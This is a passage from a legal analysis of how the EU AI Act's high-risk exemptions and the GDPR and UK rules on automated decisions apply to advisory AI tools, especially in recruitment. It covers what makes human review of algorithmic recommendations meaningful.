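#### Improving completed human work

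Article 6(3)(b) covers systems that improve the result of a previously completed human activity. A person must already have finished the work and produced a result, which the system must improve without replacing. The European Commission considers it significant that the Act says "improve" rather than "review". A system may verify or refine a result, but its provider must not intend it to produce a materially different one or to change affected people's rights or their legal or economic position.

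Permitted functions include linking each conclusion in a decision to the evidence for it, converting approved text into an accessible format, and pointing out errors or contradictions in finished work. The last is close to the limit of the exemption, because an official who learns that two paragraphs contradict each other may well change the decision. The draft seems to accept this as long as the system identifies the problem and leaves the solution to the official, since a system that offered a substantially different solution would lose the exemption.

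#### Detecting decision patterns

The exemption in Article 6(3)(c) covers systems that detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. Recital 53 gives the example of a system that looks for inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. This exemption allows a system more influence than the other three do, because the system's findings may lead someone to reopen and even replace an earlier assessment.

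The European Commission sets three limits. The human assessment must already be complete. The system may only compare it with earlier decisions, and may not use criteria derived from those decisions to propose a new assessment. Nothing may replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review, and the system must support that review by flagging the discrepancy and giving information about it. A benefits office could use a system to find eligibility decisions that differ from its usual practice, but not to suggest what those applicants should have received.

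#### Preparatory tasks

Article 6(3)(d) covers tasks that prepare for an assessment relevant to an Annex III use. A preparatory task has to come before the assessment, while a procedural task can take place during it. Recital 53 gives indexing, searching, processing and linking as examples, and requires that the output have very little potential to affect the assessment.

The exemption for preparatory tasks is the one that providers of advisory systems will most want to use, since almost any advice comes before the decision. Under paragraph 108 of the draft, most of them cannot use it. An output that informs a person's assessment can be preparatory only if it is a general input, such as supplementary information. If the provider intends the system to produce a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case, the European Commission considers the system's role decisive, so its task is never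 preparatory.

As an example of what is permitted, the draft describes a system that gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions, information on jurisdiction and internal guidelines, but does not analyse the applicant's case. If the system added "this applicant appears to qualify", it would be analysing the case, even though the official would have the same law to apply and the same power to disagree.

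People sometimes ignore advice, so calling every specific recommendation "decisive" is an overstatement. But providers can apply this classification rule just by looking at a system's output. A rule based on how much weight users give to a recommendation would require evidence that does not exist before the product is on the market.

### Profiling

None of the four exemptions applies to a system that performs profiling. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of a natural person, such as performance at work, economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. The European Commission stresses that this evaluation must involve some prediction, assessment or judgement. Sorting people by age, sex or height is therefore not necessarily profiling, but using those facts to predict who will stay in a job is.

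In one of the draft's examples, an employer audits its past hiring for bias with a system that analyses anonymised CV scores, interview notes and outcomes. This system can be exempt because it detects decision patterns. In another example, an employer uses a system to look for departures from its recruitment policy, and the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. This system also detects patterns, but it is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. A provider could miss this if it checks only whether its tool profiles applicants.

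The exception takes most systems that assess individuals out of the exemptions, since it is difficult to assess a person automatically without evaluating some personal aspect. The exemptions therefore mainly cover software that handles documents, dates and general information. Profiling makes a system high-risk only if the system's purpose is on the Annex III list, so a system that profiles a shop's customers to send them offers is not high-risk.

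### One recruitment tool in five versions

A vendor could build all five of the following products on the same language model and sell them to the same recruiters.

| Version | Likely class under the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parses CVs into a searchable database | Exempted | It organises information without judging it |
| Retrieves employment law and the company's hiring rules | Exempted | Its output is general and does not assess an applicant |
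| Polishes an evaluation that a recruiter has finished | Exempted | The recruiter has already reached the conclusion |
| Ranks the candidates | High-risk | It evaluates each applicant |
| Ranks the candidates, with compulsory human sign-off | High-risk | The sign-off does not change what the tool is for |

The European Commission's draft treats the first version as exempt, meaning a system that recognises and organises the information in CVs and stores it in an internal database for recruiters to search. The system may classify degrees into standard categories, as long as it gives them no evaluative weight. The draft calls this a narrow procedural task but cites point (d), which covers preparatory tasks. Both conditions may apply, so the slip matters little to whether the system is exempt, but a provider has to state in its assessment which condition it relies on.

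The draft also describes a sourcing tool that a recruitment agency uses to search online platforms and its own CV databases. Recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience, and the tool identifies matching profiles and generates a shortlist. The European Commission considers this tool high-risk, but a recruiter who types "five years of experience" into a search box may see little difference between it and the exempt database. The safest distinction is probably that the exempt database returns every record containing what the recruiter asked for, while the sourcing tool judges which people match and narrows the field.

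The second version is like the benefits official's reference tool. It could answer "How long must we keep rejected applications?" by quoting the relevant rule. But if the recruiter pastes in a CV and asks whether the applicant meets the requirements, the answer would be a specific evaluation of that applicant. A recruiter can ask both questions in the same chat, so the vendor has to restrict what the tool will answer as well as describe the tool carefully.

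The closest example to the third version concerns promotions. A consultancy's managers decide on their recommendations, write the justifications and assign the ratings before a writing assistant improves clarity, applies the house style and flags wording that may be biased. Company policy then requires the managers to check the text again. The European Commission exempts the assistant because it does not alter outcomes or scores and creates no new content. An assistant that added a reason the manager had not thought of would not fit this description, and language models readily add such reasons when asked to make a paragraph more convincing.

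The fourth version, the ranking tool from the draft, is high-risk even though recruiters can override it. None of the exemptions applies, because scoring and ranking go beyond a procedural task, the recruiter has not finished any assessment for the tool to improve, and each score is a specific evaluation. A tool that predicts how well people will do in a job also profiles them, which would be enough by itself to make it high-risk.

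In the fifth version, the recruiter must approve each shortlist before it takes effect. The tool still ranks candidates, so the vendor has the same duties as for the fourth version. The sign-off may be a useful oversight measure, and the vendor could describe it in the instructions for use as part of complying with Article 14.

### Linked and agentic systems

A vendor might try to avoid the high-risk class by splitting the ranking tool into modules. One extracts qualifications, a second compares them with the vacancy, and a third arranges the results on a screen. On their own, the first and third might look procedural. The European Commission, in paragraph 75 of the draft, treats the modules as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, and exemptions for individual modules then no longer apply.

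The rule also applies to agentic systems, in which AI components plan and carry out a series of linked actions. An employer might ask such a system to fill a vacancy, with one agent collecting applications, another looking up the hiring rules, a third writing assessments and a fourth inviting people to interview. If these actions together serve a high-risk purpose, the employer cannot claim the system is harmless just because one agent only looks up rules.

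A function linked to a high-risk system can keep its exemption if it is separable and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the case. The rule-retrieval tool would qualify if recruiters opened it in a separate window and nothing from it entered the ranking. The CV parser is less likely to qualify, because a ranking tool usually needs structured CVs. If the parser supplies them, the draft would treat the parser and the ranking tool as one.

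BSA (2026), a trade association for software companies, objects particularly to this part of the draft. It asked the Commission for more legal certainty and a risk-based interpretation. BSA argues that the draft would "gut this risk-based approach" by denying the exemption to a component that performs only a narrow procedural task once it becomes part of a complex system.

The complaint is stronger against paragraph 90 than against paragraph 75. Paragraph 75 requires the combined system to influence a decision or serve a high-risk purpose. Paragraph 90 repeats that condition, but then also denies the exemption to parts of "complex interconnected systems", including agentic ones, without mentioning influence. Read literally, this would make a duplicate detector high-risk just because it is part of such a system. The European Commission probably did not mean this, since paragraph 76 protects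 separable functions, and it could fix the problem by repeating the condition for interconnected systems. Without some rule of this kind, though, any provider could split a ranking tool into exempt pieces.

### General-purpose tools and Article 25

Many companies will get recruitment advice from a general-purpose assistant rather than a dedicated tool. Paragraph 12 of the draft treats high-risk uses as part of the purpose of an assistant sold for almost anything. To avoid this, the provider must set limits that are clear, concrete and coherent across all its materials, including contracts, usage policies and advertising. DLA Piper regards this as effectively a presumption against broadly marketed tools, and notes that many providers explicitly promote theirs for personnel work, recruitment, legal research or public sector decisions.

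The firm otherwise starts from the view that the user of a multi-purpose tool defines its intended purpose, and so may take on the provider's duties under Article 25. That is hard to reconcile with Article 3, which defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies. The two approaches can put the duties on different companies.

Suppose a supermarket chain uses a general-purpose assistant to rank applicants. If the assistant's vendor has consistently excluded recruitment as a use, the chain has changed the assistant's purpose and becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(c). If the vendor has advertised the assistant for every business task, paragraph 12 suggests that it was high-risk from the start. The chain then remains a deployer because it has not changed the purpose, and the vendor has to comply with Article 14. The chain's role would therefore depend on the vendor's marketing, which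 the chain's personnel department may never have read.

Providers have heavier duties than deployers. A provider has to prepare technical documentation, complete a conformity assessment, run a risk management process for the product, affix the CE mark and register the system. Data Protection Report warns that a company can take on these duties by building an agent to sift CVs or manage performance, even if it did none of the underlying development. It advises deployers to adopt policies against this and, ideally, technical controls. For instance, a company could block its assistant from accessing the applicant database.

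According to the European Commission, when a company puts its own name on a high-risk system, contracts may allocate the provider's obligations differently. A company can also become a provider by substantially modifying a system, but Data Protection Report thinks this is not generally possible with off-the-shelf tools that have a specific function. That leaves changing a system's purpose as the most likely way for an ordinary employer to become a provider by accident.

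The Digital Omnibus made the new provider's position somewhat easier. As Legal 500 explains, Article 25 now lists the information, technical access and assistance that the original provider must give a company that takes over its role. Without this help, an employer that has to design oversight for a model it did not build would be unlikely to describe the model's limitations accurately. Written agreements with the suppliers of models, tools and components are also compulsory. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

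### Enterprise tools outside the list

Much business software that gives advice needs no exemption, because its purpose is not in Annex III. For example, Annex III lists credit scoring only for natural persons. An AI system that a bank uses to assess a company from its balance sheets and financial statements is therefore not high-risk, provided the system's purpose does not include evaluating anyone's personal finances. The European Commission takes the same view when the bank assesses an owner as backer of a company loan, because the company is the main beneficiary.

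The rules for small businesses are less clear. The draft counts sole traders as natural persons in relation to their commercial activity, but its next example places a credit score for the owner of an unincorporated business outside the category if the system uses only business data. A provider that lends to plumbers and market traders would be unwise to rely on that example, because their business and household accounts are often hard to separate.

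Point 5(b), the entry on credit scoring, does not cover other financial tools such as systems that value collateral, monitor exposures after a bank has granted a loan, or set prices without assessing creditworthiness. A system that combines pricing with a creditworthiness assessment is high-risk. The Act also excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The European Commission applies this exclusion even if the output may later feed into a credit assessment, as long as detecting fraud is the system's main purpose. Such a system could therefore materially influence a loan decision without being subject to any of the high-risk duties.

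In personnel departments, the draft places the following tools outside the list:

- a desk-booking tool that matches employees with available desks
- a travel planner that suggests flights and hotels
- a parcel-tracking system that alerts the employee in charge to a likely mistake
- a training tool that gives feedback on voluntary courses to the employee alone

Whether these systems are high-risk depends on who sees the output and what they do with it. The parcel-tracking system stays outside the high-risk category only if its purpose does not also include assessing performance. If an employer uses training results to decide on promotions, the training tool comes within point 4(b). An employer could cause this by giving managers access to a dashboard, and might then become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25.

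Similarly, a system that allocates tasks is on the list if it considers punctuality, response times or customer ratings, because those describe the worker's behaviour, but not if it uses only location, stated availability or possession of a forklift permit. Either system could give a dispatcher the same kind of recommendation about who should take the next delivery.

### The dispute over narrow exemptions

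The European Commission reads Article 6(3) narrowly on the legal ground that it is an exception from rules that protect fundamental rights. There are also practical reasons to read it narrowly. Providers assess their own systems and save a great deal if they find them exempt. The exemption also ends the employer's duty to assign competent overseers, although the employer had no part in the assessment. And the list of high-risk uses already leaves out most business software, so any system that needs an exemption has a purpose that lawmakers singled out.

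Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups fear the Commission's draft guidelines will put too many systems, including general-purpose AI, in the high-risk class. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation, asked the Commission to avoid both overly broad and overly narrow readings of the high-risk list and to clarify when the exemptions apply, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*.

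A second-opinion tool would be high-risk, like the ranking tool, even if it stayed hidden until the recruiter had read the file and recorded a decision. It would then show its own assessment and prompt the recruiter to reconsider if the two differed. This order gives the recruiter a chance to form an independent judgement, which a ranking on the first screen does not. But the tool would not qualify as improving finished work, because it can propose a substantially different result, or as detecting patterns, because it makes a new assessment.

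That result is defensible, since the tool's advice may still lead a recruiter to reject someone for a bad reason. But it means a safer design does not help the provider at the classification stage. It can help only later, under Article 14(3), which scales oversight measures to the risk. How much it helps will depend on whether authorities accept lighter measures for such a tool.

The classification guidelines are not final. The Commission's original deadline for them was 2 February 2026. It published a draft in May and took comments until 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. It had not adopted a final version by 20 November, according to Legal 500, so the draft's treatment of human involvement, specific recommendations and linked systems remains unchanged for now.

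Even if the guidelines are adopted, the European Commission can still amend the law they interpret. It can add or modify conditions in Article 6(3) by delegated act, and it must review the Annex III list every year. A provider that relies on an exemption in 2027 will need to check it again whenever the rules change or a new feature starts giving users advice about a particular person.

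## What makes human review meaningful

A person's sign-off does not change how the AI Act classifies a system, but it can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR if the person's involvement is real. Regulators and courts have therefore had to work out what counts as real involvement. Their answers already apply to companies and public bodies that process personal data, whether or not their systems are high-risk.

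### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The recitals give the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

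An employer can therefore bring in a human at two points. It can have a recruiter review each application before deciding, which keeps the decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Or it can let the software decide and have a recruiter review the decision if an applicant objects. The second option is cheaper, but it is lawful only if one of the article's exceptions applies.

Under the 2018 guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a decision is not solely automated if software produces what is in effect a recommendation and a person reviews it and takes account of other factors before deciding. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how far people are involved in the decision, and at what stage, as part of its data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis that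 the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. If a recruiter reads only the tool's ranking and signs it off, the decision is still solely automated because the recruiter has considered no other factors.

Organisations often assume that there is no automated decision-making if a human supervises the system. The EDPS (2025) report on human oversight lists this as a wrong assumption.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically suspending and deactivating drivers' accounts over low customer ratings or suspected fraud, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). The fine was almost 2% of Uber's worldwide turnover for 2025, and the company has appealed. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* describes what appears to be the same case, without naming the company, and reports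 that no human assessment took place. It adds that routinely approving a system's recommendations is unlikely to be enough either. That is probably right, but the case doesn't establish how much a reviewer has to do, because it involved no reviewer.

### When the score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells lenders scores predicting whether a consumer will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers took the decisions, which is much what a vendor of a ranking tool would say.

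In the resulting judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that this did not put the score outside Article 22. The article applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to cover the calculation of a probability, which SCHUFA did automatically. The effect on OQ was significant because lenders drew "strongly" on the score, and the German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Where a score plays such a "determining role" in granting credit, producing it is already an automated decision, which Article 22 prohibits unless an exception applies.

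The Court was worried about circumvention. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind it to the people it scored. The bank might have to explain it, but generally would not have the information to do so.

The Court reached this result without examining what the bank's staff did with the score. The score could count as a decision even if a loan officer had read the whole file, as long as lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score became a decision because of a factual finding about lenders' behaviour. The same score might fall outside Article 22 if lenders often departed from it. The Court gave no percentage, so it is unclear how often they would have to do so.

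Employers should be cautious in applying the judgment to a ranking tool they run themselves. SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, which is why the Court saw a gap in people's access to information. That gap is smaller when one employer both ranks and rejects. But the risk of circumvention is the same, because the employer could call any ranking preparatory. If nobody from the bottom three hundred ever gets an interview, it is hard to deny that the ranking plays a determining role for those candidates.

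### The Dutch guidance

On 23 July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published guidance on how review works from day to day. It covers people, technology and design, process, and governance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the guidance calls for reviewers who look beyond the algorithm's inputs, screens that present data in context, manageable workloads, real authority to override, and monitoring that includes override rates. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the consultation draft from March 2025, gives examples for the four areas.

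The draft's discussion of people concentrates on facts the algorithm does not have. For example, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day. Reviewers also need at least a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. The authority suggests using a team when no one person has both that understanding and the expertise the decision requires, as may happen in medicine.

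The part on technology and design explains how a screen can steer a reviewer. A red risk score suggests fraud before anyone has looked at the evidence, and reviewers tend to judge later information against whatever they see first. An algorithm can also reduce a reviewer's job from working out a tailored solution to choosing between yes and no.

Process covers timing, workload, support and the reviewer's authority. The Dutch authority considers review less meaningful when a person only checks a finished output, because the decision has "essentially already been made". It contrasts an algorithm that labels a pupil a "slacker" with one that supplies data points from which a person draws the conclusion. The European Commission similarly distinguishes specific recommendations from general information in its classification guidelines. The Dutch authority is less strict, though, and accepts that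 a thorough analysis of a finished output can still be meaningful.

The organisation stays responsible for the results and may not pass that responsibility to the reviewer. It should involve reviewers in designing the process, test the algorithm with them before launch, and change the process when they report problems.

The draft acknowledges that reviewers may have biases that an algorithm lacks. The authority's announcement of the final guidance, *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), says that the guidance does not settle when an outcome is a "decision" or when a decision affects someone significantly. An employer can therefore follow all the advice on review and still be unsure which outputs need it.

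### The UK's statutory definition

The UK has now written the requirement that human involvement be meaningful into legislation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision counts as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it.

Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the UK has moved from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. A British employer whose review is not meaningful can often still use the tool if it tells applicants about the decision and lets them contest it with a human. Stricter conditions apply if the decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. An EU employer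 therefore has much more to gain from describing its review as meaningful.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), set out its reading in draft guidance on 31 March 2026. In ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this has an actual impact on the outcome
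- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The list is not exhaustive. The reviewer should apply it to every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering its data also does not count as human involvement. The organisation should keep a record of how the human took part.

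In one of its examples, the ICO treats a surprisingly undemanding review as meaningful involvement. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a personnel manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The manager looks only at the data that the system collected, whereas the reviewer in the Dutch authority's example finds out about the dentist.

The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May (ICO, 2026). According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the ICO planned to issue the final guidance in the summer, followed by a statutory code of practice that was not expected to take effect until 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reported that the code was still forthcoming in November. Without a confirmed final version of the guidance, it is safest to treat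 the March text as a draft.

### "Proper" review in the draft AI Act guidelines

The AI Act's own phrase is "proper human review", which appears in the exemption for systems that detect patterns in past decisions. In paragraph 102 of its draft classification guidelines, the European Commission explains that this review should be "meaningful and comprehensive" and should consider the system's result together with the elements that went into the original human assessment.

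Suppose a system flags a benefits office's refusal because it differs from the office's decisions in similar cases. To review the case properly, an official has to go back to the evidence behind the refusal and decide whether the discrepancy matters, rather than reverse the refusal because of the alert alone, since the applicant's circumstances may explain the difference.

A "comprehensive" review goes further than the ICO's criteria because the reviewer must return to the elements of the first assessment. But the term applies to one exemption, for systems that examine decisions people have already made. The Commission has not said that overseers under Article 14 must review every case this way, and few employers could do so if they had four hundred applicants for one vacancy.

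### Six conditions

These texts differ in legal force and detail, but between them they contain six conditions for meaningful review.

| Condition | 2018 guidelines | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, draft | ICO, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing before effect | Record the stage at which people take part | Before the final decision, possibly at several points | Before the organisation applies the decision |
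| Information beyond the output | All relevant data | Also facts the algorithm does not use | Data and factors behind the decision |
| Competence | Competence to change the decision | Knowledge of the subject and the algorithm | Training in logic, limits and risks |
| Authority without penalty | Authority to change the decision | Authority, and no punishment for a mistake | Discretion and authority |
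| Time | Not specified | Enough for the kind of decision | Not among the criteria |
| Real possibility of a different result | Actual influence on the result | Ability to influence the outcome | Actual impact and ability to influence |

Meeting one condition does not make up for failing another. A recruiter's review is not meaningful if they have an hour for each file but no power to change the ranking, or if they have full authority but only eight seconds per file.

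The texts treat time less consistently than any other condition, although it is probably the easiest to observe. The Dutch authority says that no ideal amount exists because it depends on the context. It quotes research on people who moderated content for a large social network and typically had a few seconds for each item an algorithm had flagged. The researcher concluded that their presence mainly gave the impression of human agency where there was very little. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, is more practical and includes a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and compulsory breaks for people who make high-stakes or distressing decisions.

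Reviewers can also have the authority to overrule an algorithm without any real possibility of changing the result. In one of the Dutch examples, an intermediary handles claims for insurers and instructs both the algorithm's designers and the reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. The reviewers may overrule the algorithm, but they know which decision their employer prefers. A personnel department would have the same problem if it let recruiters add people to the shortlist but refused to pay for more than five interviews.

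### Hard cases

#### The reviewer who always agrees

The test of meaningful review cannot be whether the reviewer changes the result, because review would then become less meaningful as the software improved. If a tool is right about two hundred applicants in a row and a recruiter agrees with it each time, a literal reading of the 2018 guidelines would make the review nominal, since the recruiter had no "actual influence on the result". By contrast, the EDPS says that a system that needs frequent corrections to avoid harm has design flaws and should not go into production.

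A better question is what the recruiter would have done with a wrong output. Baum and Laux argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) that a person who deliberately leaves an output alone is not idle if they would have stopped a defective one. The recruiter's review is meaningful if they would have noticed an applicant ranked too low and moved that applicant up the list. The two hundred agreements are no evidence either way, since someone who never opened a file would have produced the same record. The Dutch draft suggests planting misleading outputs to see whether reviewers object.

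*SCHUFA* makes this case harder in the EU. The Court relied on the fact that refusal almost always followed a low score, but the same would happen if careful loan officers checked an excellent score and kept finding it correct. A lender could point to the phrase "draws strongly" and argue that an officer who reaches the same conclusion from the applicant's payslips is not drawing on the score. But the lender would have to prove that its officers worked this way, and its refusal statistics would count against it.

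#### The reviewer who sees only the score

A recruiter who sees only a score of 82 and a name cannot consider the relevant data, so the review fails under all of the texts. Good training does not help, because the recruiter has no such data to apply it to.

The case is less clear if the recruiter also sees the data that produced the score. This seems to be enough under the ICO's criteria, since they refer to the factors on which the decision was based. The Dutch authority would ask whether the recruiter can also consider other information. Its draft gives the example of an exceptionally high amount, which a human recognises as a misplaced comma but an algorithm might treat as a sign of fraud. Another example is an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected. Reviewers can spot a typing error from the same data as the algorithm, but they may have to contact someone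 to learn why a field is empty. The authority warns that if they cannot, the decision may still count as solely automated.

The opposite problem arises when a bank employee has the applicant's payslips and bank statements but receives only a numerical score from a credit agency. The employee has plenty of other information but cannot tell whether the score is wrong, so the review cannot serve as a check on it. The review can still be meaningful if the employee makes an independent assessment and gives the score limited weight.

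#### The reviewer who must justify an override

Requiring reviewers to give reasons does not in itself penalise them. Organisations need those reasons to tell a thoughtful correction from a prejudiced one. The Dutch authority expects reviewers to be able to justify both accepting and rejecting an output, and the EDPS wants organisations to record and analyse every override.

Human review can fail even when reviewers have formal authority to override an algorithm. Staff in Polish employment offices could correct the profiles that an algorithm assigned to unemployed people, but their handbook said that the system recorded every change. A trainer who had helped to design the tool warned them not to make corrections because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. According to the research that the Dutch authority cites, staff rarely went against the algorithm.

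An employer can reduce this effect by requiring a short reason for acceptance as well, so that agreeing is no longer the easier option. The workload has to allow time for this, and recruiters may start pasting in the same sentence. Even then, disagreeing is harder when the reason is hard to put into words. The Dutch draft describes an interviewer who thinks a candidate lacks leadership qualities but begins to doubt this because an algorithm gave the candidate's letter a nine. If the form accepts only reasons that look as precise as a nine, the interviewer will usually defer to the algorithm. An override rule is therefore compatible with meaningful review if it requires a reason for both accepting and overriding the advice, accepts professional judgement as a reason, and does not expose people to punishment for an honest mistake.

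#### The reviewer who never sees the rejected

A recruiter carefully reads the files of the five applicants a tool ranked highest out of 400, interviews all five and rejects the one ranked first. The review meets every condition for those five applicants, but the other 395 received no human review.

After *SCHUFA*, the employer would find it difficult to argue that there was only one decision, whom to hire, and that a human made it, because the Court defined a decision so broadly. An applicant left off the shortlist loses the job as surely as one who interviews badly. The ICO's draft also weighs against the argument, because it applies the criteria to each decision about a person and rules out relying on spot checks.

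Automatic selection is less troubling when it only decides whose cases a human will examine. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised the Dutch government that public bodies may, without specific legislation, use automated risk assessment to select cases for meaningful human review, provided they have first investigated and dealt with the risk of discrimination. In a fraud check, the possible harm falls on the people the algorithm selects, and a human reviews their cases. The people it leaves out lose nothing. In recruitment, the harm falls on those left out, so reviewing the selected candidates does not protect the people at risk.

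Adding some randomly chosen rejected applicants to the recruiter's pile would help. The Dutch draft recommends mixing in unselected cases to keep reviewers from trusting the algorithm blindly, and the EDPS suggests auditing a fixed share of decisions, for example 10%, including both positive and negative outcomes. Either measure could reveal that the tool marks applicants down for career breaks, but rejected applicants outside the sample would still not get a human decision.

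An employer that cannot read four hundred files can instead reduce the number with a simple rule set by a person, such as requiring a forklift permit. The ICO does not regard applying such a rule as a decision by the system, because the human has already made the decision. Or the employer can admit that the first sift is automated and try to rely on an exception, perhaps by arguing that the volume of applications makes automation necessary for entering into a contract. It would then have to provide human intervention to rejected applicants who request it.

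### Does pressing a button escape the rules?

EPIC (2026), an American privacy organisation, objects that the ICO's guidance covers only decisions without meaningful human involvement. It sees a "massive loophole" for cases in which a person acts solely on the system's conclusion, because the software would make all the meaningful decisions and the person would just press the button.

This reading of the draft goes too far. The ICO requires active involvement, and someone who presses a button without looking at the data has not assessed the decision or considered the factors behind it, so the decision remains solely automated and the safeguards apply. The draft also defines a decision as a conclusion that may influence actions or engage a person's rights, which is broad enough to include some scores before anyone acts on them.

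EPIC's concern is more convincing as a point about enforcement. The employer judges whether its own review is meaningful, and if it decides that the review qualifies, it does not have to offer the safeguards for automated decisions. Applicants who receive a rejection signed by a recruiter cannot tell whether the recruiter opened the file, so they have little reason to complain. The record the ICO recommends is useful only if someone asks to see it. In the impact assessment for its draft, ICO (2026) acknowledges evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. EPIC adds that some errors can no longer be corrected by the time a person contests them, because someone else has the job.

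Lawmakers could close the gap by giving people some rights whenever the system is used, whoever takes the final decision. The AI Act does this for Annex III systems through its duty to inform people and its right to an explanation, which both apply even when the system only assists a human. With these rights, an applicant would at least know that there was a score to ask about.

### Taking part in a decision and overseeing a system

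Baum and Laux argue that Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act concern different human roles, which they define by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but they can prevent, change or override them. Someone whose sign-off is compulsory is always in the loop, even if they sign without reading.

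Baum and Laux argue that the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR requires only that a human was present in the chain, so an inattentive gatekeeper can satisfy it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight. They define an overseer as someone who is in a position to monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially, and whom the organisation has systematically prepared to do so. By that definition, a recruiter who approves every shortlist unread is a gatekeeper but not an overseer. A head of personnel who watches the rejection rates and can suspend the tool may be an overseer without approving any shortlist.

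The two roles also protect people at different times. Checking the figures on Fridays can help the head of personnel improve next week's shortlists, but it comes too late for someone the tool rejected on Monday. Good oversight of the system therefore does not replace the review of individual decisions that data protection law requires.

Advisory systems do not fit this scheme neatly. Their users are gates because they always take the decision, yet Article 14 expressly covers advice to human decision-makers and requires that overseers can disregard it in a particular case. The recruiter who receives the advice is the obvious person to do that. Baum and Laux reply that one person can hold both roles. The recruiter is a gate for the shortlist, which needs their approval, and a switch for the scoring, which runs without them. This works, but the recruiter's category then depends on where one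 draws the boundary of the process.

They accept that combining the roles is risky, because someone who helps run a process may lack the distance to judge it. They suggest adding an independent overseer to examine overall patterns, and designing the system to show when the user's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. They concede that neither measure removes the tension between the roles.

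Their contrast also depends on reading Article 22 without its later interpretation. Regulators have rejected token human involvement since 2018, and the UK has written "meaningful" into its statute. In practice, a regulator applying either version would consider the reviewer's authority, competence and influence as well as their presence.

Data protection law and Article 14 still differ in what counts as success. A recruiter might open every file, understand the tool, be able to overrule it without fear and spend fifteen minutes on each applicant. This review meets all six conditions, and the decisions are not solely automated. If the recruiter still misses most of the tool's mistakes, the review is meaningful under data protection law but does little to reduce the risks that Article 14 is supposed to address.

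## Evidence on how people review AI advice

For years, lawmakers required human review without much evidence on whether reviewers catch a tool's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on how public bodies use algorithms. Some restricted decisions by software alone, some preserved officials' discretion to depart from the advice, and some required meaningful oversight. Green found little evidence that any of these approaches worked.

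A restriction on solely automated decisions is easy to evade by adding a person who signs off on them. Giving that person discretion to override the tool does not reliably help either. American judges often departed from risk scores, but typically to detain defendants whom the tool had recommended for release, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Police in London instead trusted a live facial recognition system too much, judging its matches to be correct at three times the real rate. But Green cited one encouraging case, an evaluation of a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

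Green argued that if people cannot oversee an algorithm in the way a policy requires, the policy creates a false sense of security, and public bodies adopt algorithms they would otherwise have to fix or drop. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before using an algorithm.

Much of this evidence concerns risk scores and older kinds of automation. Regulators have since specified what meaningful review involves, which none of Green's 41 documents did. More recent experiments with professionals and language models mostly support Green's doubts about reviewers, although some reviewers failed by ignoring good advice.

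### Hiring on biased advice

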